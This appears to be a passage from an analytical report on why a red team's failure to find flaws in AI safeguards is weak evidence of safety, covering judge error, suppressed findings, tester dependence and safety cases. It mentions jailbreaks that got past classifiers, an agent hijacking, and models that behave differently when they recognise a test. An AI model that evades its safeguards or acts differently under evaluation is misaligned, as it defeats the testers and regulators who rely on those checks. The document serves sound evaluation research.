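Even with good requests and a clear criterion, whoever scores the answers makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that testers should expect to report:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two models each fail on half of all requests, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each model's answers. The second model still looks less safe because the judge makes different mistakes on each. It catches 76% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, for an expected reported failure rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which raises the expected rate to 60%.

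When failures are rare, most flagged answers are false alarms. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests and the judge flags 16% of its harmless answers, 1,000 answers will produce about 160 false alarms and at most one or two real failures. A reviewer has to read the flagged answers and dismiss nearly all of them, and can easily dismiss a real failure by mistake. In a sample of harmful answers from Fable 5.1 that Franco read, about a fifth began like refusals or as educational material. One described the request as emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise, so a reviewer who stopped after the first sentence would have recorded a refusal.

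AI judges disagree about such cases as much as people might. Of the same 6,840 flagged answers, one of Franco's judges called 20% harmful and another called 66.5% harmful.

### From a forbidden answer to harm

An answer that breaks the rules may not be able to hurt anyone. Researchers often test models by asking how to build a bomb, although, as Feffer and colleagues note, related information is available on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. They ask anyway because a model that answers has a weak safeguard, which may also fail on questions whose answers are harder to find.

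Probably the best argument for taking Amazon's finding seriously is that if a simple change of wording got past the classifiers, another might get something worse past them. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so attackers can get into this "safety margin" without reaching the behaviour that the company most wants to prevent. If so, testers should find plenty of bypasses inside the margin and hardly any beyond it. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak is consistent with this, but UK AISI's progress towards one suggests that skilled attackers can get further.

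Harm can also come from answers that break no rule. An attacker could combine such answers with their own skills, much as Amazon's researchers had to take several manual steps to turn repaired code into test scripts. A judge who scores one answer at a time would count none of the attacker's answers as a failure.

### From misuse to safety as a whole

The disputed tests of Fable 5 were about misuse, mainly in cybersecurity. People who read that a model is "safe" may also expect it not to flatter them, invent references or delete their files. A search for cyber jailbreaks doesn't test whether the model does any of these things.

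Resistance to one kind of misuse is a poor guide even to resistance to other kinds. In Franco's comparison, 0.28% of cybersecurity attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, but 21.7% of attempts to get misinformation did, a higher rate than for the other two models. With its successor, Fable 5.1, the success rate of one attack method on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the rate for simple persuasion across all subjects rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a different program to attack Fable 5.1, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but he thinks their direction is real.

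Anthropic's list excludes fraud and scams from its cyber classifiers unless they involve something like malware. It is reasonable to leave the rest to other safeguards, but a victim of fraud might have expected the test to cover fraud.

### How cryptographers define a break

Cryptographers avoid many of these arguments by defining a break before anyone attacks. In one standard definition for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and has to say which it is. Guessing would be right half the time, so an attacker with a stated amount of computing power breaks the cipher by doing noticeably better than that.

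Someone who can only tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" has still broken the cipher, whether or not the messages matter. Cryptographers also count the 2011 attack on AES as a break in the academic sense, although no computer could carry it out. They can record a break first and argue about its importance later, while Anthropic and the government had to argue at the same time about whether there was a failure and how much it mattered.

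A precise definition can still leave something out. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could recover messages from a widely used form of RSA encryption by studying a server's error replies. The scheme might have counted as secure under a definition that ignores such replies. Cryptographers already had a stricter definition that covers such attacks, and designers used it more widely afterwards.

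AI developers can't copy this approach completely. Who the attacker is doesn't affect whether they can tell two encrypted messages apart, but it often affects whether a working exploit is harmful, because security professionals write exploits as part of their job. Anthropic's draft acknowledges that only the context separates legitimate from harmful uses in this category, and a model usually can't verify it.

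### Fixing the criteria in advance

Developers could still fix much of this problem by settling their criteria before testing. Feffer and colleagues want red teams to state the criteria for success and the acceptable level of risk before they begin. A developer could publish the forbidden tasks, the number of tries, examples of borderline answers that do and don't count as failures, and the judge's error rates for each model. Judges could score answers without knowing which model wrote them. A developer that had been dismissing four failures in five could no longer do so, and in the earlier example a clean report would again lower the chance that the model is unsafe to 10% instead of 46%.

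When people disagree about the right definition, testers can score the same answers under several definitions and publish all the results, as Franco did with his judging rules. This takes little extra work once the judges have voted, and it lets readers apply the definition they care about.

However, a definition can be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who count an answer as a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus". A more realistic danger is that a developer chooses a lenient definition in advance. If the burglary testers had announced beforehand that they would count only instructions unavailable elsewhere, their null result would have been honest, but it would have hidden the three complete sets of instructions.

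Fixed criteria can also exclude failures that nobody thought of. A test that counted only dangerous instructions as failures would have missed GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a severity level but never lower it, and a similar rule could let them add failures after the test but not remove any. This would produce more false alarms, but nobody could get a clean report by explaining a failure away.

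Publishing a criterion doesn't oblige anyone else to accept it. Anthropic said before the launch that it was looking for universal jailbreaks, but the government acted on a narrow one. Someone also has to decide whether a phrase such as "meaningful assistance" applies to a particular answer, and in June 2026 the people deciding worked for the developer, its largest investor and a government already in conflict with the company.

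## When the testers depend on the developer

Skilled testers with a clear definition of failure can still produce results that mislead the public, because most of them work on terms the developer sets. They can depend on the developer in four ways.

The developer may choose and pay the testers, who then have a reason to please it. It may also decide what they test, for how long and with what access, which affects their chance of finding a flaw. If it controls publication, a flaw they find may never become public. Teams that look separate may have learned the same methods, sometimes from the developer's documents, and so miss the same flaws. Readers therefore learn little from the word "independent" unless they know in which respect the testers are independent. A government institute, for example, might take no money from a developer but still need its permission to see an unreleased model.

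### A flaw that never reaches the report

Let d be the detection rate, and let h be the probability that a flaw the testers have found never reaches the published report, which still announces that they found nothing. A flawed system can then get a clean report in two ways. Either the testers miss the flaw, or they find it and somebody leaves it out:

probability of a clean report for a flawed system = (1 − d) + d × h

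If testers find a flaw 90% of the time and every flaw they find is published, a flawed system has a 10% chance of getting a clean report. If sound systems always get clean reports, a clean report is then ten times as likely for a sound system as for a flawed one. If half of the discovered flaws are removed before publication, a flawed system's chance of a clean report rises to 55%, and a clean report is only 1.8 times as likely for a sound system. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance of a flaw at 35%, not 9%.

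This can happen without anyone lying, since a lawyer may think a finding is too risky to publish. The table shows how much more likely a sound system is to get a clean report than a flawed system is.

| Detection rate | No findings left out | 1% left out | 10% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

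The factor can't exceed 1/h, however good the testers are. If half of all findings go unreported, even perfect testers give a factor of only 2, which a mediocre team would match if all its findings were reported. Hiring better testers therefore gains such a developer little.

Withholding a whole report has a different effect. Suppose a developer hires one team and publishes either its full report or nothing. Any clean report it publishes keeps the factor of ten, since the testers did find nothing. Silence suggests a flaw, because a flawed system leads to silence 90% of the time, while a sound one does so only if the developer has another reason not to publish. But readers can't notice the silence unless they know a test took place. Announcing each test before it starts would solve this, and would also stop a developer from hiring several teams and publishing only the most flattering result.

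### Hiding a flaw and fixing it

A developer may also leave a flaw out of its final result because it has repaired the flaw. If testers with a 90% detection rate examine 1,000 systems, half of them flawed, they catch 450 of the flawed systems and miss 50. In this example, a repair works four times in five and never adds a new flaw, and a second round of testing also catches 90% of the flaws that remain.

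| What happens to the 450 systems with known flaws | Systems with a clean report | Flawed systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports every flaw | 550 | 50 (9%) |
| The developer hides half of the flaws | 775 | 275 (35%) |
| The developer repairs every system but doesn't retest | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |
| The developer repairs every system and retests | 919 | 59 (6%) |

Repairing flaws and retesting gives the best result of the four cases, and hiding flaws gives by far the worst. Yet a developer could truthfully announce "no known unresolved flaws" in three of them, and in the other, nobody outside could contradict the claim. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs to know which flaws the testers found, which version they attacked afterwards, and who confirmed the repair.

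Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) comes fairly close to this. The two government institutes attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release, and the company lists five examples of what they found. One was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than block only that attack. The institutes then received later versions to test. Readers must trust Anthropic that the list omits nothing important, but they have more reason to believe a company's report of no failures if it has published failures before.

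### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably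 skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers put about half of 473 plants under a new system, in which each plant was randomly assigned an auditor who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

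Towards the end, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. In the engineers' checks, 19% of readings fell in that band.

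Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms produced fewer false readings under the new one, so the result can't be explained by more honest firms choosing to join the new system.

We can use these figures to estimate how strongly a clean reading indicated compliance. Under the old system, about 44% of readings should have been over the limit, and auditors reported roughly 65% of those as compliant. If auditors never invented a violation, a clean reading was only about 1.5 times as likely when the plant complied as when it didn't. Under the new system, auditors reported about 14% of violations as compliant, which raises that ratio to about seven. For airborne particles under the old system, the ratio was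 1.1, so a clean reading was almost no evidence of compliance.

The plants also polluted less under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate reading because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work, and checking the readings does less good if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator reformed its system in 2015 and now requires random assignment.

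Dependence may be harder to detect in red teaming than in the Gujarat audits. An auditor who takes a proper sample gets roughly the right number, so a false report usually requires skipping the work or inventing a reading. A red-teamer who wants to be hired again only has to stop looking a little early, and can then truthfully report finding nothing. A second measurement can't expose this the way the engineers exposed the auditors. Planting a flaw could, because a team that has stopped trying will miss it.

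If testers published how many requests each attack worked on, readers could check whether unusually many attacks fell just short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak, similar to the suspicious band below the limit.

### Sponsored drug trials

Testers can favour a client in subtler ways than inventing readings. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and these trials generally look well run. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

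Sponsored trials did no worse than unsponsored ones on the usual checks of methods, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers conclude that sponsorship brings a bias that the standard checklists don't detect.

A drug company can favour its product without breaking any rule of good method, for example by comparing a new drug with too small a dose of an old one. A developer has the same freedom when it chooses the model, harms and kinds of attack its testers will study. If it has them test where its safeguards are strongest, it can publish everything they write and still get a favourable report. Readers won't detect this bias if they check only whether the testers worked carefully.

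Some of the difference in medicine may have an innocent cause, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Only four papers compared results on harmful side effects, the evidence most useful for judging safety tests, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference. The 27% figure is therefore evidence that sponsorship can matter even in careful research, but applying it to red teams as a correction would be a mistake.

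The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Readers of a red-team report should likewise look at what the testers tried and found before reading the developer's summary.

### Separate teams that miss the same flaw

Hiring several teams can help, because one may find a flaw that another misses or prefers to overlook. It helps less if the teams tend to miss the same flaws, which can happen even when all of them are honest.

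Software engineers once had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works very well if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

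Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

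One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

In one case, more than one student overlooked the same possible arrangement of points when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They caution that they studied one small program and the result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing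 some critics of misdescribing it.

Red teams probably share blind spots for similar reasons. Suppose half of the flaws a model might have are easy, and any team finds them 90% of the time, while the other half are obscure, and any team finds them 30% of the time. On average, one team misses 40% of flaws. If misses were independent, two teams would both miss 16%. In this example they both miss 25%, nearly all of them obscure.

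A null result from one team therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. A null result from a second team multiplies them by only a further 1.6, and one from a third team by about 1.5. These figures assume that the teams have nothing in common except that they find the same flaws hard to detect. Shared tools and training would further reduce the benefit of adding teams.

In AI, the same organisation may also test several companies' models. FAR.AI, which ran the search for universal jailbreaks described earlier, tests unreleased models for many leading developers. If its methods miss a certain kind of flaw, that kind of flaw could go unnoticed at several companies at once.

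A developer's help can also narrow what testers look for. Anthropic told the government testers how its safeguards worked and what weaknesses it already knew about, so that they could concentrate on promising areas. That probably made each team better at finding flaws. But if every team starts from the same documents, they may all overlook whatever the developer overlooked. A developer could reduce this risk by briefing one team fully and another not at all.

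### Two reports from one team, or one each from two

Common sense suggests that two sources reporting the same thing are better evidence than one source reporting it twice. Philosophers call the general version of this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, imagine an instrument that is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer. An unreliable one gives a favourable answer with probability a, whatever the truth. They found that favourable reports from two separate instruments support a hypothesis more than two such reports from one instrument only if

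1 − 2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) > 0

In one of their examples, a and r are both 0.2. Two favourable reports from the same instrument then raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. An unreliable instrument of this type rarely gives a favourable report, so an instrument that gives two in a row is probably reliable.

This exception doesn't help a developer that keeps using the same red team. A red team's favourable answer is that it found nothing, and a poor team gives that answer nearly every time. When a is at least 0.5, the formula always gives stronger evidence from two separate teams than from one team reporting twice. Suppose half of all teams are perfect, the other half never find anything, and the chance of a flaw is initially 50%. One clean report lowers that chance to 33%. A second clean report from the same team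 leaves it at 33%, while one from a different team lowers it to 20%.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier object to Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that an unreliable instrument gives a new random result each time. They assume instead that an unreliable source is consistently biased in one direction, which better describes a testing team that wants another contract. Under that assumption, two separate sources always give more support than one source used twice.

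They nevertheless call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb", because testing two different consequences of a hypothesis sometimes supports it less than testing one consequence twice. These exceptions arise only when a true hypothesis might fail the test. If a safe model would pass every test, then under their formulas testing different properties always gives more support than testing the same one again. So when false alarms are rare, a developer that can run one more round of testing should usually give it to a new team looking for a different kind of flaw.

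### What testers gain from the developer

Testers who depend on a developer often find more, because the developer can give them access that outsiders lack. Anthropic let government testers work on unreleased safeguards and on versions of its models with no protection, so they could develop an attack against a weak system and then refine it against stronger ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt. The company says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and that testers found more complex flaws when the work went on for months.

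CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI provided similar help, giving UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, unprotected models, internal policy guidance and access to the programs that monitor conversations. The auditing game with a hidden objective, described earlier, also suggests that testers depend on what the developer provides.

A clean report from a well-equipped team can be stronger evidence of safety than one from outsiders, even if the developer hides some of what the team finds. Suppose insiders detect 90% of flaws, but the developer hides a fifth of their findings. A clean public report from them multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 3.6. A clean report from outsiders who detect 30% of flaws and publish everything multiplies those odds by only 1.4. The insiders' report is stronger evidence as long as the developer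 hides less than two thirds of their findings.

The comparison is less reassuring to a reader who doesn't know how much the developer hides. Planting flaws can show how well the insiders find them, but it can show what happens to the findings only if the test also covers publication. Someone outside the company could plant a flaw without telling its managers and check whether it appears in the final report.

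CyberScoop also reports that work with CAISI uncovered two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI's engineers first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. The engineers may have been entirely sincere, but if their view had been final, even an accurate account of what the company believed would have left out a serious flaw.

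Readers are best served when testers have an insider's access and an outsider's freedom to publish. Government institutes have come closest so far because developers don't pay them, but they still need developers' cooperation. Anthropic calls its work with the two institutes voluntary, so a company that disliked a finding could presumably invite them less often. This doesn't seem to have made UK AISI lenient, since it found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI published that fact. Governments also have their own interests. CyberScoop mentions experts who worried that both governments were neglecting technical safeguards so that their companies could compete more freely.

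### Who may report a flaw, and who may talk about it

Most people who break a model don't work for a government, and they have worse terms for reporting it than government testers do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a formal way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

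In October 2025, Barton-Cooper himself wrote to xAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. In the formula above, h was 1 for that flaw until he made its existence public.

The confidentiality agreements attached to OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid bounties remove a check on both companies, because successful testers who are free to speak can publicly contradict a false claim of a null result. If a company would hide half of all findings, but four out of five testers would object in public when their finding disappeared, the share that stays hidden falls from 50% to 10%. With a detection rate of 90%, the factor in favour of safety then rises from 1.8 to 5.3. Testers could object by stating that a flaw exists, without describing it.

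Confidentiality can also lower the detection rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News reader who wrote that a bounty on biological risks suited their interests perfectly but that the agreement was a lot to ask. If skilled people stay away for this reason, testing finds fewer flaws even though the developer hides nothing. Bounties that last only a month or two and cover one product and one type of attack have the same effect.

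The developers also grade the submissions, often by criteria that participants can't see. Gleave, whose organisation has contacts at most of the large companies, says that they listen but dispute how serious a flaw is and decide alone when to fix it. His criticism deserves some weight because he is publicly complaining about companies whose models he tests. But his organisation could gain from rules that give outside testers a larger role.

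Companies may have a legal reason to ignore a report. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence in court. A company might therefore be legally safer if it never acknowledged the report. Outside researchers face legal risks too, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Companies that promise not to sue honest security researchers don't always extend that promise to jailbreaking.

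*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every affected company. Sharing reports matters because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a confidentiality agreement with one company may prevent the finder from warning the others.

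In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by having an outside body grade each jailbreak, tell all affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. A developer could then no longer suppress a finding on its own.

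### Audits and embedded evaluators

Better reporting channels help people who have already found a flaw, but they do little to help outsiders find flaws, because outsiders still lack access. Several proposals for formal audits try to improve both reporting and detection.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed in January 2026 that auditors get deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. It would grade audits by how much assurance they give, from audits of limited length at the lowest grade to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers interpret null results, because a report of "no serious flaw" deserves much more trust when it comes from an audit at the highest grade than from one at the lowest.

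Gujarat's experience suggests what else an audit system would need. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could choose the testers and set a fee that covers serious work. Planted flaws could replace the engineers' repeat measurements as a way to check the testers' work, and testers who caught more of them could earn more. Random assignment would be harder to copy because few teams can attack a leading AI model well, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Assigning teams at random could send the weakest one to the most dangerous model. The outside body could instead choose testers by skill, as long as the developer had no say.

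In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. An evaluator who follows a model through its development could see the rounds of testing that found flaws as well as the one that found none, and would notice if a finding was dropped before publication. That should raise the detection rate and lower the share of hidden flaws, provided the evaluator may publish without the company's approval and the company can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding.

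Working side by side with a developer for months can also erode an evaluator's impartiality. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat trial gives some reason for hope, since the same audit firms became much more honest once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An embedded evaluator would share an office with the people whose work they judge, and might gradually adopt their views about which risks are plausible and which are far-fetched.

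## What a null result can carry in a safety case

Before an airliner or a nuclear reactor goes into service, its makers often have to write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments, in which a red team's failure to find a flaw is one piece of evidence among several. How strong that evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

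### How strong the evidence has to be

A developer can release an unsafe model or needlessly delay a safe one. Let L be the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. If an unsafe release costs 100 times as much as a delay, releasing makes sense only when the model is at least 100 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. The odds that it is unsafe must therefore be no more than 1/L after testing. Since those odds are the odds before testing multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Kaur arrives at

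required likelihood ratio = 1 / (L × odds before)

With even odds before testing and L at 100, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. Two independent clean campaigns, each with a 90% detection rate, give exactly 0.01 if the testers never raise a false alarm. If they wrongly flag 10% of acceptable models, each clean campaign has a ratio of 1/9. Two then give 1/81, or about 0.012, so the developer needs a third. Requiring three clean campaigns would delay about 27% of acceptable models, because an acceptable model would pass all three only 73% of the time.

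The table shows how the requirement changes with the starting odds and the stakes, for campaigns that catch 90% of unsafe models.

| Chance that the model is unsafe, before testing | Cost of unsafe release, relative to delay | Required likelihood ratio | Clean campaigns needed, no false alarms | Clean campaigns needed, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | 2 | 2 |
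| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.0011 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 6 | 7 |

These small numbers depend on a detection rate of 90%, which is generous. At the rates measured in AuditBench, and still assuming no false alarms, reaching a ratio of 0.01 would take six clean campaigns with the best tool, 11 with ordinary chat and 19 on the hardest models. The campaigns would also have to be independent.

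Unpublished findings also raise the number of clean reports needed. If a developer drops half of its testers' findings before publication, a flawed model gets a clean report 55% of the time, and the developer needs eight such reports to bring the combined ratio below 0.01. This assumes that the developer decides independently whether to publish each finding. If there is instead a 50% chance that it suppresses every finding and a 50% chance that it publishes them all, one clean report still has a ratio of 0.55, but eight only lower it to 0.5, because a developer that suppresses everything always produces clean reports.

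The rule leaves out the options between full release and delay. A developer can release a model only to trusted partners, or release it widely and monitor it closely for problems. Both options reduce the harm that would result if the developer were wrong about the model's safety, so the developer needs less evidence.

### From testers' hours to a level of risk

Sorting models into safe and unsafe is also rather crude, since most safeguards eventually fail for somebody. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) instead estimates how much harm a model adds. In its hypothetical example, a developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

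The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the model's safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause a particular harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

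Constant account bans would waste the testers' time, so the main test has no bans. Testers instead learn when the company would have banned them, and the developer adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The next step turns this effort into a delay for the attacker. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but lose time on the way. If r requests would have taken time t, and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes E(r), then

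chance of success after t + E(r), with safeguards = chance of success after t, without safeguards

A delay reduces risk because some attackers give up. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they are willing to persist, and how much damage a success would do. The expected annual harm is

attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average covers all the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. The developer makes this calculation for a world with the safeguarded model and a world with no such model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

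An invented example shows how the steps combine. Ten people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. With the unprotected model, the work takes 60 requests, sent one a day.

| Situation | Days of work | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.40 |
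| Safeguards that cost an extra day per request | 120 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Safeguards with a universal jailbreak that takes ten days to find | 70 | 35% | 0.35 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.38 successes a year. Safeguards that delay the attacker by a day per request cut this to 0.08. But the model still adds 0.33 if the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in ten days, so developers have good reason to report universal jailbreaks separately.

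A null result gives the developer only a lower limit on E. For 1,000 clean hours, the lower limit on the average search is 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. In the example, eight weeks of searching would bring the attacker's total to nearly 120 days and the risk to roughly 0.10 successes a year. This result is useful even though it doesn't show that the model is unbreakable. But it holds only while each attacker has to search alone. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, other attackers can skip the search, and their total falls back to 60 days.

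### Acting after release

The developer in the worked example therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team monitors social media, can buy jailbreaks on black markets, and may spend months on one idea. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. The developer could therefore respond in time even if its clean record had no predictive value. The month and the simulation's settings are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

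This argument only works for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are probably among them, since a working exploit can do damage within hours. The argument is also hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm, or when there are so many ways to cause it that no set of requests represents them all.

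If red-teamers almost never find a jailbreak, the developer also learns little about how quickly it would fix one. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variants of any jailbreak that is found and giving each to a different tester, to see how long the variants survive patching. If red-teamers find no jailbreaks at all, the developer would have to plant a weakness to run this test.

### The other claims in the argument

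The red-team result supports only part of the case. The developer must also show that the test requests are representative, that the tested safeguards match the released ones, that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. It must estimate well how much bans hinder attackers and how persistent the attackers are, and it must keep its safeguards running. In all, about ten lower-level claims need support. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten were true. The release may still be safe if a claim is false, because the developer can leave some room for error by choosing pessimistic estimates elsewhere.

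The evidence for many of these claims is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

They advise the developer to hire testers with a record of beating safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and make sure that none of them owns shares in the company. They also say that, apart from routine patching, the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks. These rules address several ways a null result can mislead.

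As part of the case, Clymer and colleagues could argue in May 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument is now weaker, because models have become better at telling tests from real use, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer writing the same case now would need to measure this effect in its own model.

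### Guidance from UK AISI and OpenAI

The worked case follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025. A developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Red teaming belongs to the third step, alongside fixed tests and automated attacks. The institute also wants outside parties either to gather the evidence or to check what the developer gathered.

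The first step turns a rule for customers, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Red-teamers can test this requirement.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training as well as release. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

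The guidelines include repeated red teaming of the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case and for any one of them to be able to veto the run. A veto gives a worried reviewer more power than the testers had before the GPT-4o update, when good measurements outweighed their unease. But all the reviewers mentioned work for the company, and the guidelines don't cover release to the public.

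### What other evidence adds

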